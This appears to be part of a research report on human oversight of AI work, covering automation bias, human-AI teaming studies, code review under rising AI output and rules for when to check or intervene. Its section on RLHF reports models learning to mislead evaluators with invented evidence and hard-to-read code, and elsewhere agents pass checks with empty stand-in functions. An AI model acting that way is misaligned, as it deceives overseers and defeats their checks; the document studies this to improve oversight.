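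*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test of whether experts notice errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors, and the experts stated how far they agreed with each rating. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

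A 10% false-alarm rate matters more when the AI system is usually right. Suppose it gets 900 of 1,000 ratings right. At these rates, experts would object to 44 of the 100 wrong ratings and 90 of the 900 right ones, so about two thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

The experts could also revise their own ratings. They changed 21% where the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Some of these changes may have moved away from the AI's rating, so the errors may have corrupted fewer than 21% of the experts' ratings. The experts often recognised a bad AI rating without changing their own.

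The 44% detection rate doesn't measure automation bias alone. Judging teaching is partly a matter of opinion, so an expert may have agreed with a planted rating because it seemed defensible. To isolate the bias, researchers would have to show the same errors to people who believed a colleague had made them.

### When people and AI do better together

Automation bias would matter less if people still improved on the AI's work overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, for a total of 370 comparisons. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI offered its output and a person made the final decision.

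The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

This comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance whether a person or the AI is better at a task. Choosing the higher of two measured scores also slightly favours whichever did better by chance in that experiment.

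A person and an AI system working together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but did better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks wasn't, because it rests on only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail.

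Combining people with AI produced a gain when people were better alone (g = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers ran the same experiment with hotel reviews and with photographs of birds, and the AI was right 73% of the time on both. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was lower than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help.

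The following estimates use the revision formula and assume that the AI's suggestions were right 73% of the time. For accuracy on the hotel reviews to fall to 69%, people must have overruled at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. If they corrected a third of its errors, they overruled about 18% of its right answers. On the bird task, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. People who know a subject seem to be better at deciding when to trust the AI, as Ohlsson's theory would predict.

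Most of these experiments used older forms of AI. An October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI alone.

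In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but in the update, people gained more from AI that explained its output. The update also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance. Neither of the update's results shows that explanations or divided work caused the improvement, since the studies that used them may also have differed in other ways.

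*AutoAnalysis* itself used AI agents to search for papers, choose which to include and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent from a different model family checked more. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were small and that models from different families can make the same errors.

### Training models on human approval

A model may also learn to produce errors that people don't catch. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, this training rewards the model for giving them.

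Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the output came from the model before or after training.

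The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
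| Programs, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs more accurate. In the first setting, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The evaluators' explanations suggest why they missed the errors. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, so the students relied more on tests they wrote themselves. One of its programs passed all of these tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of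 the full set but failed the first test a student wrote.

The students checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain those results. Lack of time may have contributed to the results for passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read that much, so judgements made in three minutes depended heavily on the model's own argument.

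Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a large part of the findings. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially vulnerable to models that exploit the reward. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. However, they don't dispute the general argument that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

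It is therefore uncertain whether the training caused the effect, even in these small models. The dispute has less bearing on the figures from before the training, when experienced readers and programming students working under time limits already approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs.

### Using models to criticise other models' work

Another model may be able to point out errors that people miss in a model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write comments attached to specific lines of code. To make training examples, OpenAI paid contractors to add subtle errors to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had to check that a critic model missed each error in at least one of three attempts.

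CriticGPT found many more of the errors planted in code than contractors reviewing it without AI help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the code contained ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library being used. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely have done better than the models.

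CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened in 6% of cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people saw critiques only for answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, and the critiques may have swayed some of them.

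The critics raised more false alarms than people did. They reported errors that weren't there and complained about trivial points. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = predicted quality + λ × number of comments

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real errors but also contain more false ones.

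When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, and less often added their own. They therefore mainly filtered CriticGPT's list, and an error missing from the list had a good chance of staying in the code. The test used short pieces of code, so it didn't measure how well this works on a program spread over many files.

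The same researchers tested using the model that predicts the quality of a critique to pick out the most doubtful answers for people to review first. When people started with the answers whose critiques scored highest, they were more likely to find a real problem, and the critique was less likely to describe a problem that didn't exist.

Newer critics still miss errors, and different critics miss different ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. People also find omissions hard to detect.

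Combining systems also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. Someone who received every system's comments would have to work out which were right, and the study doesn't show how long that would take. Each paper also contained ten planted errors, which is probably more serious errors than most published papers have.

In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models had to judge which of two proposals for a machine-learning experiment was sounder, when the proposals differed by a single flaw. They often missed the flaw, and their answers depended on the order of the proposals. They also favoured detailed and conventional designs, even when the detail or the convention was the flaw. The paper treats its scores as optimistic because a real proposal can have several flaws and doesn't come with a sound version to compare.

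### Code review after output doubled

AI can increase the amount of work that people at a company have to check, whereas laboratory studies keep that amount fixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before merging them into the program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

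Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the goal. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The changes had also become larger. Since early 2025, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
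|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Approvals without a comment stayed at about half of all pull requests. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, so the fall in comments doesn't measure exactly how much checking was lost. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month while approving roughly twice as many changes without comment.

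The reviewers gave AI-written code at least as much attention as comparable code. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. After the goal was set, the AI-labelled changes also received 9% more comments and took 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People there formally reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster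 on average than people's, but those from four of five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in the open-source projects it studied, most pull requests that people had written with AI closed without an explicit review.

### Why a flat revert rate doesn't show that errors were caught

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

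These figures could mean that the AI reviewers caught the errors that people no longer looked for, or that more errors were getting through. He and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the AI reviewers found, so both explanations remain possible.

A merge rate partly measures how strict the reviewers are. If they approve more changes without reading them closely, the rate can stay high while the code gets worse. A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and traces it to a specific change. People usually notice a crash but may miss a slightly wrong report. The table uses invented numbers to show how the revert rate could stay the same while undetected errors quadruple.

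| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with a serious error | 50 (5%) | 160 (8%) |
| Errors noticed and reverted | 20 (40% of errors) | 40 (25% of errors) |
| Reverts as a share of changes | 2% | 2% |
| Errors still in the program | 30 | 120 |

Developers also fix many errors with a new change instead of a revert. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old errors or for new ones in AI-written code. If developers were mainly repairing the AI's errors, fixes could have increased while the revert rate stayed the same.

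Some errors would also have appeared too late to be included in the study. AI wrote most of the code only towards the end of the period, and a fault in rarely used code may take months to cause trouble. Counts of reported errors can also be much lower than the real number, as they were in Barker's hospital.

He and colleagues conclude only that there is no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. To find out how many errors got through, researchers would have to examine a random sample of merged changes much more closely than the original reviewers did. Planting known errors in changes before review would show what share of them the human and AI reviewers catch, as it did for the experts who checked the teaching ratings.

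## Ways to divide the work between people and AI systems

A reviewer with twice as many code changes can't study each one as closely as before, so somebody has to decide what an AI system can do unsupervised, which results a person should check and when a person should step in. Engineers faced the same decisions about simpler machines long before language models.

### The Fitts list

The best-known way to divide the work comes from the Fitts list, a set of 11 statements about what people and machines each do better. It appeared in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Designers who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. The table paraphrases the version that de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

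| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
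| Reasoning inductively, from cases to general rules | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his coauthors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. Language models now recall more facts than any person and can improvise, both of which are on the list as human strengths. Calculation and routine work are on it as machine strengths, but the models that Sinha and colleagues tested often got a running total wrong, and those that Laban and colleagues tested damaged documents during routine edits. Comparisons between people and AI systems can also go out of date within months, as the first results on ARC-AGI-3 did in 2026.

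Dekker and Woods (2002) raise a more basic objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that when a machine takes over a task, it usually also changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills. They want designers to ask how people and machines can get along, rather than who does what.

For example, pilots who hand the flying to a computer have to keep track of which mode it is in, a job that didn't exist before. Woods and colleagues describe the 1992 crash of an airliner near Strasbourg, in which the crew apparently entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The computer was in another mode, where the same entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

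The 1951 report had already urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they break down, three decades before Bainbridge made the same argument. Fitts wrote in 1962 that trying to make a list had been a trap. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a description of how designers actually work, automating a function when a machine performs it better. They add that theories of cooperation between people and machines don't specify whether to automate a particular function.

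The list also compares how well people and machines perform without considering what happens to their errors. Suppose an agent makes five errors in 100 reports and an analyst makes eight. Under the list, the agent would get the work. But if colleagues catch six of the analyst's errors and only one of the agent's, the analyst's reports would still contain two errors and the agent's four. Four more recent rules address this gap, because each depends on how somebody will notice or repair an error.

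### Delegating work whose errors show

One rule is to delegate work in which errors become obvious because a test fails, a measurement is clearly wrong or a forcing function blocks the next step. Three examples support this rule. The translation of Bun had a compiler and tests to check it, Python code stayed nearly intact in Laban and colleagues' document test, and the rate of false claims was low in the telecom conversations, where the customer could check the result at once.

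The rule protects only against errors that the tests cover, and the new version of Bun had errors that no test caught. An agent may also pass a check without doing the work, as some of the Bun agents did with empty stand-ins for functions.

Forcing functions can refuse an impossible command, do nothing, or try to work out with the user what the user meant, but they have a further limit. Woods and colleagues point out that a system can block a wrong action only if it allows just one legitimate way to carry out each intention or can infer the intention. Otherwise it would nag the user by questioning almost every action. The runtime that Yan and colleagues built could demand a pairing rule before every merge because any merge needs one. No comparable requirement would have stopped the research agents from choosing a weak idea, since a good study can start in many ways.

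An error signal also has to be visible to the person who needs it. When an oxygen tank exploded during the Apollo 13 mission, its pressure reading rose from 996 to 1,008 pounds per square inch in one second, then fell to 19 three seconds later. None of the three people monitoring the data noticed, because the screen showed the pressure as digits among many others, with no record of how it was changing. Woods and colleagues recommend displays that put each value next to related ones, highlight changes and show how far events depart from what was expected. An agent's report on the Kp files could follow this advice by stating that it read 8,759 rows from each file and expected 8,760, since the first number alone would mean little to most readers.

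Sometimes designers can remove the opportunity for error. Physicians setting up an automated infusion controller for heart surgery often skipped one step, which appeared on a single page of a 40-page manual. The device did not show that the step had been missed, and physicians could check only by disconnecting the whole assembly. Redesigning the device so that nobody has to remember the step would be more reliable than telling people to be careful.

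### Keeping actions reversible

Even a visible error causes harm if nobody can undo it in time. Woods and colleagues cite the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who argued in 1985 that the number of errors with lasting effects depends largely on whether people can see bad effects as they emerge and reverse them. They call the time available for this the recovery interval. A system with a long recovery interval tolerates errors well.

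The mode confusion suspected at Strasbourg had happened before. A British Airways crew flying the same type of aircraft set a rate of descent when they thought they were setting an angle. A warning that they were too close to the ground gave them time to abandon the approach and climb. The Strasbourg crew had less than a minute to notice the error and didn't recover.

An agent has a long time to recover from a mistake when it edits a copy of a file, and almost none when it sends a payment, publishes a report or deletes the only copy of something. The rule is therefore to require approval only for actions the agent can't undo.

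Requiring a person to approve every action would defeat the purpose of delegating the work. Woods and colleagues discuss a proposal that every member of a flight crew should consent to each change of mode. They call the problem with this proposal the dilemma of delegation, because automation meant to reduce people's work would require them to check every input. If an agent takes 200 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, a person spends 100 minutes approving them. If only five of the actions are irreversible and the person approves only those, it takes two and a half minutes, and they are more likely to read each request properly.

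Saved copies help with recovery but not with detection. If an agent corrupts a ledger in its third edit and somebody notices after the twentieth, restoring the copy from before the third edit also discards the 17 later edits, some of which may have been correct. The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more good work a restore can discard, so a saved copy is most useful when somebody also periodically compares the current version with it.

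Whoever sets the checkpoints must also know which actions are irreversible, and this isn't always obvious. Sumner, for example, didn't ban the commands that the Bun agents used to undo one another's work until he saw the damage. The best evidence for reversibility comes from aviation and medicine, so it doesn't show how much checkpoints would improve AI agents' results.

### Using a reviewer who didn't do the work

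Woods and two colleagues reviewed studies of real and simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants and found that it was mainly crew members with a fresh point of view who corrected wrong assessments. This agrees with the finding that operators needed an outsider to see that they had misdiagnosed a problem. Both findings suggest that the person or model that did the work shouldn't be the only one to check it.

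A fresh view of a language model's work can come from a new session of the same model, or from a different model or a person. A new session doesn't have the earlier work in its context as its own output, so it should be less subject to the self-correction blind spot. But it still lacks any knowledge the original session lacked, such as the fact that a particular file format has no header row. A different model or a person may have that knowledge.

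How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

The table gives the results when each reviewer misses 40% of errors.

| Correlation between misses | Errors missed by both, per 100 | Extra errors caught by the second reviewer, per 100 |
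|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 (identical) | 40 | 0 |

Studies have found both large and small overlaps in the errors that AI systems miss. The two agents in Anthropic's shop, which ran on the same model, seemed to miss many of the same problems, while the review systems that Litvak tested found many more planted errors together than the best one did alone.

The desktop traces collected by Duan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models from the same company aren't always the most alike. Of the tasks where at least one model repaired all its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 both did so and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't on 25.5%, while the two Claude models did so and Kimi didn't on at most 13.8%. Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi, the two stronger models, may simply have succeeded on the same moderately hard tasks. Repairing one's own errors also differs from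 finding someone else's, so these figures can't replace a direct test of whether two models miss the same errors when they review work.

A person may know something that a model doesn't, as when the employee knew about the law on onion contracts. But people have little time, and they tend to accept plausible output. If they see only the problems a model has flagged, they also tend to miss what the model missed. A person who looks through a few results before seeing the model's comments is more likely to find something new.

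### Intervening when an agent is unlikely to recover

Agents repair many of their errors without help, so intervening may be unnecessary or may interrupt a repair already under way. Duan and colleagues therefore propose intervening only when the agent is unlikely to recover alone, and they built a predictor called ReCoF to identify those cases.

ReCoF receives the task goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the step where the error occurred. Each step can include the agent's reasoning, its action, the feedback and a screenshot. Several small classifiers, trained on 559 earlier errors, estimate from the text and images how likely the agent is to leave the error unrepaired. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, makes a separate yes-or-no prediction. A formula then combines the estimates, adjusting each classifier's weight according to the language model's prediction.

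The researchers tested ReCoF on 238 other errors from desktop tasks. In the table, recall is the share of unrepaired errors that the method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged errors that stayed unrepaired.

| Model running the agent | Recall of GLM-5.3-Flash alone | Recall of ReCoF | Precision of ReCoF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% | 75% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 64% | 72% |
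| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 59% | 71% |

The published percentages imply that the test included 120 errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of which 53 stayed unrepaired. ReCoF would have flagged about 40 of those and missed 13. It would also have flagged about 18 errors that the agent later repaired. The figures for Kimi K2.5 are less certain, because they appear to rest on only 18 unrepaired errors.

The researchers marked the wrong step for ReCoF, which doesn't detect errors itself, so in real use something else would have to find that step first. If a detector found 60% of the unrepaired errors and ReCoF flagged 65% of those, the combined system would flag 39% of the unrepaired errors. The researchers also didn't carry out any interventions, so the test shows that recovery is partly predictable, but not that stepping in at the flagged points would have helped.

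In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did intervene in agents' runs, with discouraging results. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether a run would fail. Given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

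The table compares success without the critic to success in the best of four versions with it. HotPotQA questions require combining several facts, GAIA has general assistant tasks, and ALFWorld has simulated household chores.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
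| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a condition equivalent to the revision formula, applied to whole runs. Intervention helps if it rescues more failing runs than it spoils successful ones. In the notation of that formula, this requires:

failure rate without intervention > f/(f + d·r)

Here *f* is the share of successful runs that intervention spoils, and *d·r* is the share of failing runs that it rescues. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, intervention rescued 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of successful ones, so it should help only when the agent's failure rate is above 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time without intervention, so the condition predicted a small gain, and the full test produced one. On HotPotQA the agents usually succeeded, so there were more successful runs for intervention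 to spoil.

The rates of rescue and spoiling partly reflect luck. They come from comparing two separate runs of each task, and an agent that succeeds half the time will often succeed in one run and fail in the next even if nobody intervenes. Luck has less effect on the overall change in success, and the losses for MiniMax-M2.1 are too large to be due to luck.

The interventions were also crude, because the warning told the agent that it would probably fail but not what was wrong. Better guidance might rescue more runs and spoil fewer. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic that predicted failure perfectly would, on its own, have raised success by only four to eight percentage points. They recommend trying an intervention on about 50 tasks before using it widely.

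More specific guidance has worked better in programming. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects when a coding agent has gone off course and adds a correction to its context. Its developers call the approach effective, but some corrections came after the agent had already recovered. Others led the agent to stop and consult the user, which added to the user's work even when the correction was justified. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Wink was evaluated in a 15-day comparison in real use and notes that such interventions depend on an assessment of the run that can be wrong.

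### When a check is worth its cost

All four rules leave open how much checking to do. A simple calculation can help. A check pays when:

chance of error × chance it goes unrepaired × chance the reviewer finds it × loss > cost of the check

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its reports, and 45% of those errors go unrepaired. A reviewer finds 60% of the remaining errors, and each error that nobody finds costs $500. Reviewing a report then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.6 × $500 = $13.50. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the review saves more than it costs only if it takes less than 13.5 minutes.

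The 45% is the share of errors that agents left unrepaired in ReInBench's desktop tasks, and the other numbers are invented. The next table changes one term at a time.

| Change | Value of the check |
|---|---|
| None | $13.50 |
| Chance of error falls from 0.10 to 0.02 | $2.70 |
| Chance of no repair rises from 0.45 to 0.67, as in ReInBench's website tasks | $20.10 |
| Chance that the reviewer finds the error falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | $6.75 |
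| Loss rises from $500 to $10,000 | $270.00 |

The stakes are multiplied by the reviewer's chance of finding the error, so if that chance is zero, the review is worth nothing however high the stakes. For example, a reviewer who can't tell a wrong average Kp index from a right one won't catch the error by reading the report. The money would be better spent on a test that exposes it.

The terms also affect one another. Errors that an agent leaves unrepaired are probably harder to notice than those it repairs, so a reviewer who finds 60% of all errors may find only 20% of those that remain. At 20%, the check is worth $4.50. An organisation would have to measure the reviewer's success on finished work to use the rule properly.

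The calculation leaves out the harm that a check can do. With these numbers, 95.5% of the reports are right before anyone checks them. If the reviewer introduces errors into about 2.8% of those, at the same loss of $500 each, the harm cancels the benefit of checking. This is how an accurate critic could still lower the agents' success in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues.

By the same calculation, if the first reviewer misses 40% of the remaining errors, an equally good second reviewer adds $5.40 if the two miss errors independently, or $2.70 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

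A predictor such as ReCoF would change the estimated chance that an error goes unrepaired. Suppose somebody knows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has made an error. The test results imply that the chance of no repair is about 70% if ReCoF flags the error and 21% if it doesn't. If help works 60% of the time and an unrepaired error costs $500, stepping in is worth about $210 in the first case and $63 in the second. If an interruption costs $100, it would make sense to help only with the flagged errors.

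De Winter and Dodou list expected-value calculations among the many methods that researchers have proposed since 1951, and warn that detailed models tend to apply only to narrow cases. The rule here is simple enough to apply widely, but every organisation would need its own figures.

### Whether people should keep checking

The rule takes the loss as given, but somebody has to decide what counts as a loss. On one view, people should therefore keep choosing the goals and judging the results, while agents do the work in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of agents, describes such an arrangement. People there still decide what to study, which findings deserve more work and when to expand, halt or release a system. Very little of what the coding agents wrote was high-level planning.

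A good argument for this view is that tests can't reveal a badly chosen goal, because whoever writes the tests derives them from the goal. The agents that wrote research papers ran their experiments competently, but their reviewers thought the ideas weren't worth pursuing.

OpenAI also reports that agents need a lot of human steering during a task. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. The agents might have succeeded without help in some of these cases, since researchers may step in to add a preference or because they have changed their mind, as well as to correct an error. An AI classifier judged the sessions, and the analysis left out those with uncertain outcomes. The figure comes from OpenAI's own staff and tools.

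The opposing view is that human checking will soon add little. In the same report, success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even a person who did nothing else would have only eight hours to check about 25 hours of agent work. Vaccaro and colleagues' review found that when the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person made the results worse on average.

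OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. If it works, people would choose fewer of the research questions and check less of the work. But a company's target is weak evidence that the system will exist by then, or that it will choose questions well.

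The decision rule shows where the two views differ. If the chance of error falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the check in the example is worth $1.35, which would rarely cover the cost of reading a report. But organisations tend to give more important work to systems they trust. If the loss from an error therefore rises to $50,000, the check is worth $135. If the remaining errors are also so hard to see that the reviewer finds only 6% of them, its value falls back to $13.50.

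An organisation could therefore stop reading most of an agent's work and still have good reason to keep people in charge of goals and irreversible decisions. It would also need to keep estimating how often the agent is wrong, for example by thoroughly checking a small random sample of results. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, so a fall in reported errors would prove as little as the steady revert rate did at the company He and colleagues studied.
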